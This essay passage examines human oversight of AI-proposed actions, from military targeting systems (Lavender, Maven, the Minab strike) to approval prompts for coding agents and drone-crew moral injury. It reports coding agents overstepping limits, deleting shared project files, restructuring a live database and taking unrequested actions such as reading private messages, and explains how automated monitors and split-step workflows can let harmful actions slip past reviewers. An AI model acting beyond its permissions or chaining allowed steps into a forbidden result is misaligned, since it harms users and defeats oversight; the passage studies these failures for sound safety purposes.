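The best-known testimony about such checks comes from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described software that marked people as suspected militants. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The resulting list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, an American news programme that interviewed Abraham. A second system helped the army strike people on the list when they were at home at night with their families.

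Abraham, excerpted in Longreads (2024), reported that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. In testimony that the Guardian published at the same time, an officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

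Checking only a target's sex can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeated the investigation's figure of a 10% error rate for Lavender. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked wrongly, and the men among them would have passed the check however alert the officer was.

Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per target would take about 206 hours. At five minutes per target it would take about 3,080 hours, which 50 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in eight days. An army with a large intelligence service could probably have spared that many officers, so the speed of the software does not by itself explain why the checks were so short. But five minutes would have helped only if officers had also looked at the underlying intelligence.

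The Israeli army disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is advisory and humans make the key decisions. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

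The two accounts are partly compatible, since a human can make every final decision, as the army says, and take 20 seconds to do it, as the officers say. They conflict over whether anyone had to examine the evidence behind a name. Neither account establishes how the whole army worked in practice, because one comes from six anonymous officers and the other covers the army's rules, not how long its officers spent on each target.

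### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated how the system identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. Previously, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

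US forces relied on Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day and included Anthropic's Claude model.

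Stanley said under oath that AI had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That is about one target every three minutes, but each check could have taken longer, because many people work at once and may have reviewed some targets before the war. If each target needed two hours of fresh checking, that would have taken 4,000 hours, or about 125 people working eight-hour shifts on all four days.

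On the first morning, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. It had been inside the naval compound, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Air Force Times described. The school also had its own website.

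Years before the strike, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them. Investigators found that the people preparing the strike had missed the note and that the relevant computer systems did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

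Planners also had more general alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to sources who spoke to CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, July). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

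If those reports are right, Minab is a poor example of simple automation bias, because the commanders overrode a warning on their computers and trusted an old database entry. They could have done the latter without AI.

There is less evidence about Maven's part in this strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg also reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed old intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relayed those findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but of the four causes, the headline mentions only AI.

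A slower, entirely human process could also have led to the strike on the school, since the bad data came first. AI may still have contributed by producing so many targets that nobody had time to recheck them. Deciding between these explanations would require the Pentagon's records of who checked the site, when, and what they could see. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and there was no sign by early December that it had released the report.

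### Does a human decision provide a real check?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces use AI but said humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Joseph Votel, a former head of the command, told Task & Purpose that his staff used to leave a lot of information unexamined because it had too few analysts. Software that examines more of that information could give reviewers better evidence.

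Several people may also review a strike, as they do with Reaper strikes. This protects against mistakes more when their checks are independent. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each miss one bad target in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one bad target in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all rely on the same database entry, and it wrongly labels a school as a naval building, they will probably all miss the error. The lawyer could approve an attack on the school after correctly concluding that a naval building is a lawful target.

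Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Joe Chapa, an ethicist who has written about drone crews. Cooper's statement concerns who decides, so it does not address the witnesses' question of whether that person can judge the proposal.

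### When a random machine disagrees

Even reviewers who have formed their own judgment may abandon it when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments that tested this.

Participants first saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. Each photograph had a symbol showing whether enemies or civilians were there. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

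The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. It did not analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of who was right. Participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly.

| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
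| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than random guessing when the robot disagreed with them. The loss in accuracy over the whole task was only about half as large as the table suggests, because the robot agreed in the other rounds and people then nearly always kept their answers.

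The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid had about the same influence whether it was in the room or projected onto a screen. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Reviewers who use software through an ordinary screen are therefore not obviously less likely to be swayed by it.

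Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and in one sense it was, because the advice was worthless. But switching can be reasonable if you believe the adviser is better than you. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 55% chance that her own answer is right and that an independent robot is right 70% of the time. If it disagrees, the chance that she is right falls to

(0.55 × 0.30) ÷ (0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70) = 0.34

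so she should switch. Her error is believing the 70% without evidence. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, and in both experiments those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more. A military reviewer who never learns which approved targets were mistakes would have just as little evidence about how far to trust the software.

The experiments did not copy real targeting procedures, and participants were not recruited for military expertise. The task also made people doubt their own memory, which gave them a strong reason to want help. The robot could talk participants out of a strike more easily than into one, because they were more willing to change an answer of "enemies" than an answer of "civilians".

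### Soldiers who trusted the software too little

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, points to the opposite tendency. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The experiments provided strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's recommendation, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations.

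These participants are much closer to real reviewers than Holbrook and colleagues' students are. But they knew they were in a study, and nobody was waiting for them to finish a list of targets. An officer who hesitates over one hypothetical strike might still approve dozens a day in wartime. The tasks also differed, since the students had to weigh their own memory against a machine's, while these participants had to judge a recommendation to kill.

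A reviewer who distrusts all of the software's proposals does not necessarily judge them well. In signal detection terms, the reviewer has lowered the criterion for a veto and will block more good targets as well as more bad ones. If explanations only make people more willing to approve, they help when the software is right and do harm when it is wrong. According to the study's summary, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is more encouraging, but the summary does not report that participants became better at spotting bad targets.

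The participants' feelings may also have affected their decisions. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, placed people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its results suggest that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. These studies show that people do not always defer to machines, but they do not predict which way a particular reviewer will err.

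### Responsible without control

In Campbell's *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (2026), Jesse Kirkpatrick, a military ethicist at George Mason University, suggests that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". The Lavender officers lacked such control because, by their own account, they had neither the time nor the information to judge the names they were given. The analyst who noticed the changes in Minab had the information but apparently no authority to take the site off the list.

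The British pilot who insisted that an armed man was a farmer was in a better position than a reviewer with only nominal control over targets proposed by software. He could see the man, he could wait, and the decision to fire was his. Both might have to live with a mistake, but the reviewer's would be a decision they had signed without really making it.

Approving targets proposed by software could cause moral injury, which can follow from failing to prevent a wrong. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that feeling responsible was among the strongest correlates of moral injury in drone personnel. A reviewer who mistakenly approves a strike on a school may feel that they should have caught the mistake, even if nothing on the screen could have revealed it. *Conscientious Centaurs*, from Marine Corps University, makes a theoretical case that people who fight alongside autonomous weapons may come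 to feel responsible for what the weapons do by themselves.

Other people may also blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes more than on how automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

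Being blamed is different from being morally injured. A reviewer can accept blame for an approval without feeling guilty, or feel guilty although nobody blames them. But blame can contribute to moral injury when it involves betrayal. If leaders set a pace that made checking impossible and then punished a reviewer for not checking, the reviewer would have good reason to feel betrayed.

The Pentagon has not publicly said who was at fault for Minab, so the case does not yet show a crumple zone. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. People could also blame the software, as Erfan's headline suggests. In other cases, nobody may be able to assign blame. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI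 warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

### Could the machine absorb the guilt?

Kirkpatrick cautions that whether AI increases moral injury is an open question. AI might reduce it. A reviewer who accepts a machine's proposal can think of the choice as the machine's, much as volunteers in the obedience experiments felt less responsible when someone else gave the order. The reviewer may also never see the target's children or the aftermath of the strike, and seeing civilians harmed was the clearest risk factor in the studies of drone crews.

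One of the Israeli officers described something like this to the Guardian. Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the officer said, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The remark could mean that the software spared the officer some of the burden of choosing whom to kill, or that the officer trusted it more than a grieving colleague to choose fairly. It is a single remark from wartime, and it doesn't show how the officer felt a year later.

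Writers on military ethics tend to see such relief as a danger. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing risk is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. EPPC's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, an opinion article from a conservative think tank, warns that handing over the decision to kill can deaden the conscience. If they are right, a calm reviewer might have stopped looking closely. But both works are arguments, and neither measures guilt or how well reviewers check targets.

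Both hypotheses could be true of the same person at different times. An officer who trusts the software may be comfortable through months of approvals, then feel guilty or betrayed when a target proves to have been a school. Something similar happened to Bennet Miller, who trusted human intelligence until a dead man's name came back on the list. But an officer can only react this way after learning of the mistake. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews about Minab, so even people who took part in the strike may not know where the process failed. Researchers who found little distress among reviewers would have to ask whether those reviewers had ever learned what happened to the people they approved as targets.

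## Approving the actions of AI agents in bulk

An AI agent that writes software works by running commands, typed instructions that make a computer copy a file, install a program or delete a folder. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default showed the developer what it proposed and waited for a yes or no before running a command or changing a file. A single session can produce hundreds of these prompts, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

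Most proposed actions are harmless, but a few are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted parts of a shared project from a remote server. Another tried to restructure a live database.

The approval prompt may give the developer little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a command they refused, so these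 counts do not measure how often review fails.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

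Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands.

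Anthropic published these figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and the main uncertainty is how well the test represents real work.

The testers had no stake in the code. Some may have noticed the dangerous command and approved it anyway, because nothing in a test environment seemed worth protecting. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and a command like "python3 setup.py" would probably have been harder to catch.

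Each tester saw only one planted danger, so the study cannot show whether someone who approved one dangerous command would be more careful with the next. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Someone who approves without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later group may have included more people who approved without reading. If so, the figures overstate how much any one person's attention declined.

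Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers refused. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger (a problem of discrimination) or were reluctant to refuse anything (a problem of criterion).

Some evidence comes from real projects, where users did have something to lose. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison is weak evidence because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, but it gives no sign that people become reliable reviewers when the code is their own.

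### Single commands and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99 in 100 were safe. But ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, and after 50 prompts the testers refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous ones. If the two groups behave alike, users late in a session are only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an average one.

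Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Plans probably get more scrutiny because they are easier to judge. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language before the agent starts, and the developer can compare it with what they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

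The 39% rejection rate may therefore mostly reflect disagreements about what to build rather than dangers people caught. To find out whether people review plans more safely than commands, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people noticed it, which Anthropic's study did not do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a company does not allow customer data to leave its network. An agent copies a customer table into a temporary folder, later compresses the folder, and later still uploads the compressed file to a site where the team shares test results. A supervisor could reasonably approve each step, especially if 40 other requests came in between.

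Reviewing only the plan has the opposite weakness. "Clean up old files" is a sensible plan, but a command the agent runs to carry it out might also delete a colleague's files. A supervisor who approves the plan still needs some check on commands that could do lasting damage.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. A developer who refuses a command to empty a database may object only to that command, or may want the agent to leave the database alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that tools let people specify which they mean. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This is a problem for any tool that uses past approvals to decide when it can stop asking.

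People who are careful in other ways do not necessarily read approval prompts closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 67% of the other developers, but the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less close review for six of the seven types of action.

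The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and developers who know more about the risks may also be more willing to admit taking shortcuts. Still, it gives little reason to expect that warning supervisors about the dangers alone would make them read each request.

### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists studied similar failures long before AI agents existed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar. In his laboratory experiments, people became less likely to detect a brief signal the longer they had been watching. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Since the early 1960s, researchers have asked whether people become less able to distinguish signals from noise or start to require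 more evidence before reporting a signal.

The testers' decline after 50 prompts resembles this effect, but Mackworth's signals vanished almost at once. A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so even a supervisor whose attention has faded has time to read it. After 50 harmless requests, the testers may instead have been approving out of habit.

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

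*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to recognise a target did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may overstate the true effect.

The effect was also stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A supervisor of a coding agent gets similar feedback, because the work continues and nothing breaks after nearly every approval. Applying the finding to supervisors is an inference, since the analysis covered visual searches, not permission prompts.

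Inattention is another explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. That may be closer to what happened to Anthropic's testers. Someone who reads a clearly dangerous command should not need much more evidence to refuse it, so many of the testers who approved it had probably not read it.

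If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who answers 200 prompts a day, five days a week, would see about one dangerous prompt a week. She would catch one about every seven weeks at the testers' overall rate, and one every 20 weeks at their late-session rate. If most of the commands she missed caused no visible damage, she would have little reason to think she was reviewing badly.

### Tests with AI systems

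Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic test detected, and in two it had an error that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Better Python programmers caught more errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

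A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, one visible failure does little to keep a supervisor careful through a long run of harmless requests.

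People can also fail to notice that a system they rely on is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked about changes in the system. Participants' trust in the system fell, but so did their confidence in their own diagnoses, so some may have sensed that something was wrong and blamed themselves.

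*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group decided on only ten, including all seven that went too far, because an AI model had already allowed eight routine actions.

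The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and those who judged only ten blocked 53.9%. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, this difference could easily be due to chance. But removing the routine requests did not produce the clear improvement one might expect if repetition had been the main problem.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
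|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden error in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, all actions | An unrequested action | 7 of 18 decisions | 59.6% |
| Yan, routine actions removed | An unrequested action | 7 of 10 decisions | 53.9% |

People caught the fewest problems where problems were rarest, as the research on rare targets predicts. But the studies differed in many other ways. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action in a session of about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands in the middle of other work. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were also so mild that approving them was hardly a mistake. For example, more than four fifths of participants in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

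### Mental fatigue from overseeing AI

Supervising agents can be tiring even when the agents save work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The activities they most often rated as demanding were understanding code they had not written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying.

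Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the rate as 18% in software development, 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers and leaders. Some people described a "buzzing feeling", mental fog or headaches.

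Workers who reported brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue than other workers and made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors, according to UNLEASH (2026). The survey cannot show that overseeing AI caused these errors, because people who take on several agents may already have had heavier workloads, and people who have just made a serious mistake may be more likely to remember being exhausted.

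The 14% figure is also not comparable with the burnout rates for drone crews, because someone could answer yes to the brain fry question after one bad afternoon with an AI tool, while a high burnout score requires frequent symptoms. The survey does suggest that the volume of work already strains some supervisors of AI, even though their work involves no war or killing.

That volume may grow as people run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced users at one research organisation, ten of whom had run several coding sessions in parallel more than 30 times. A developer who does this has to recall what each agent is working on before judging its next request.

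### Fewer and harder cases

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. In auto mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

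Experienced users had already been moving from approving each action to watching for moments to step in. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues add that experienced users in that study interrupted the agent more often.

In a report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They want people to make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. Developers seem to want similar checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

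An automated check that approves most actions and refers the rest to a supervisor would change what she sees. Suppose an agent requests approval for 1,000 actions, five of which are dangerous. If she reviews them all, one in 200 is dangerous. If the check approves 980 and refers 20 to her, including four of the dangerous ones, one in five of the actions she reviews is dangerous. She has more time for each and more reason to be suspicious, but the fifth dangerous action goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

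*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this arrangement using a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe, because routine requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need. This result depends on assumptions about how people tire, and the paper did not test human reviewers. Yan's experiment did test them and found no benefit from removing routine requests, although 18 decisions may be too few to tire anyone.

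Supervisors could also lose skill. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automating routine work takes away the practice people need to step in when automation fails. A developer who no longer sees ordinary commands may find it harder to recognise an unusual one. The cases that reach her would also tend to be ones the automated check could not settle, so they would take more effort to understand than the requests she used to approve.

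Outside coding, the change may be slower. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Even for coding, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. A supervisor who now sees only those requests may make far fewer decisions, but a wrong approval could take down a service or destroy records that many people depend on.

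## What the drone evidence predicts for supervisors of AI agents

Like a drone crew that hits the wrong house, a supervisor who approves a command that wipes a clinic's appointment records has unintentionally helped to harm people through a screen. But she saw a line of text instead of a house, she may have answered 200 other requests that day, and probably nobody died. How far the drone findings apply to her depends on which of these differences matter.

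### The two jobs compared

In the table, "higher" means that a feature of the job should make the condition more common among supervisors than among drone crews, and "lower" means the reverse.

| Feature | Drone crew | Supervisor of AI agents | Moral injury | Exhaustion | Cynicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the harm | Watches the strike and its aftermath on video | Reads text, and may never hear what happened | Lower | Slightly lower | Unclear |
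| Sense of responsibility | Aims and fires the weapon | Approves an action that software chose | Lower at first, may rise later | Little effect | Little effect |
| Real control | The pilot can refuse to fire | Anything from a working veto to nominal control | Higher where control is nominal | Little effect | Higher where control is nominal |
| Volume | Many hours of watching for each strike | Up to hundreds of requests a day | Higher | Higher | Higher |
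| Time per decision | Minutes to hours | Often seconds | Unclear | Higher | Higher |
| Team | Three people, plus a controller, a lawyer and a commander | Often one person | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Legitimacy of the work | Killing in war, which can be lawful and still seem wrong | Mostly ordinary business | Lower | Little effect | Depends on the employer |

Some of these entries have stronger evidence than others. The 2018 and 2026 studies of drone crews linked bad reactions to civilian harm and to feeling responsible, and the Air Force surveys linked exhaustion to long hours. The entries for teams are closer to guesses, since support from colleagues only weakly changed the effect of combat events on moral injury. Spending less time on each decision could raise or lower the risk. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on a request never gets to know the people it affects, but she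 may later regret not taking longer. Nobody knows how much weight each feature deserves, so the "higher" and "lower" entries can't simply be added up.

People who supervise swarms of drones have a job somewhere between the two. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews the ethics of swarms that search disaster areas and help rescuers decide whom to reach first. The operator sees heat signatures, video and the software's own estimates, but cannot touch or comfort anyone. Longo rejects the assumption that distance protects such operators, and describes three risks:

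- A constant flow of information can make operators feel more in control than they are, until a sensor fails and they feel powerless.
- Operators may feel that they failed morally even though they broke no rule and nobody has blamed them.
- Operators who doubt that the software's criteria are fair may lose trust in the organisation that told them to use it.

The review has no measurements of swarm operators and relies partly on research about drone crews, so it adds little independent evidence. But it shows how operators could suffer moral injury without killing anyone. A swarm operator could feel guilty about a survivor whom the software ranked too low. Xue and colleagues describe a similar helplessness in drone crews who watch but cannot intervene.

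### Workload will wear down more supervisors than guilt will

About 20% of drone crew members had high exhaustion in the 2012 survey. In Griffin and colleagues' survey of combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, 6.0% had probable moral injury. The two surveys covered different people and used different questionnaires, so they show only roughly how much more common exhaustion is than moral injury. Supervisors of AI agents will see much less suffering than either group, so moral injury should be even rarer among them.

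The drone surveys are weaker evidence that supervisors will be exhausted. Crews blamed their exhaustion on rotating shifts and six-day weeks, and a software developer who approves commands during office hours has neither. Wu and colleagues' survey is better evidence for such developers, because most of the developers in it found much of the supervision demanding. A company that needs someone awake around the clock to approve its agents' actions would recreate much more of the drone crews' schedule.

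Military cyber operators are a partial test. They attack and defend computer networks, often from a base near home. In *Cyber Operators Are Deployed in Place* (2026), Kurt Sanger, a former lawyer at US Cyber Command, notes that they are largely spared the graphic images drone crews see. They still work odd hours, get called back at short notice and cannot tell their families about their day. Cyber Command ran roughly 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before.

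An Air Force study found that shift work, shift changes and long hours contributed to stress and burnout in cyber operators, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. Researchers at the US National Security Agency found that operators were on average 16% more fatigued after an operation than before it, according to eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations*. Screen work can evidently exhaust people even when it shows them no deaths. But these reports do not cover moral injury, so they cannot show that guilt is rarer than exhaustion among cyber operators. Sanger also cites a Bloomberg report that as many as five people who worked at or alongside the command died by suicide within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Officials have not established that the deaths are connected, and the deaths are not evidence for either explanation.

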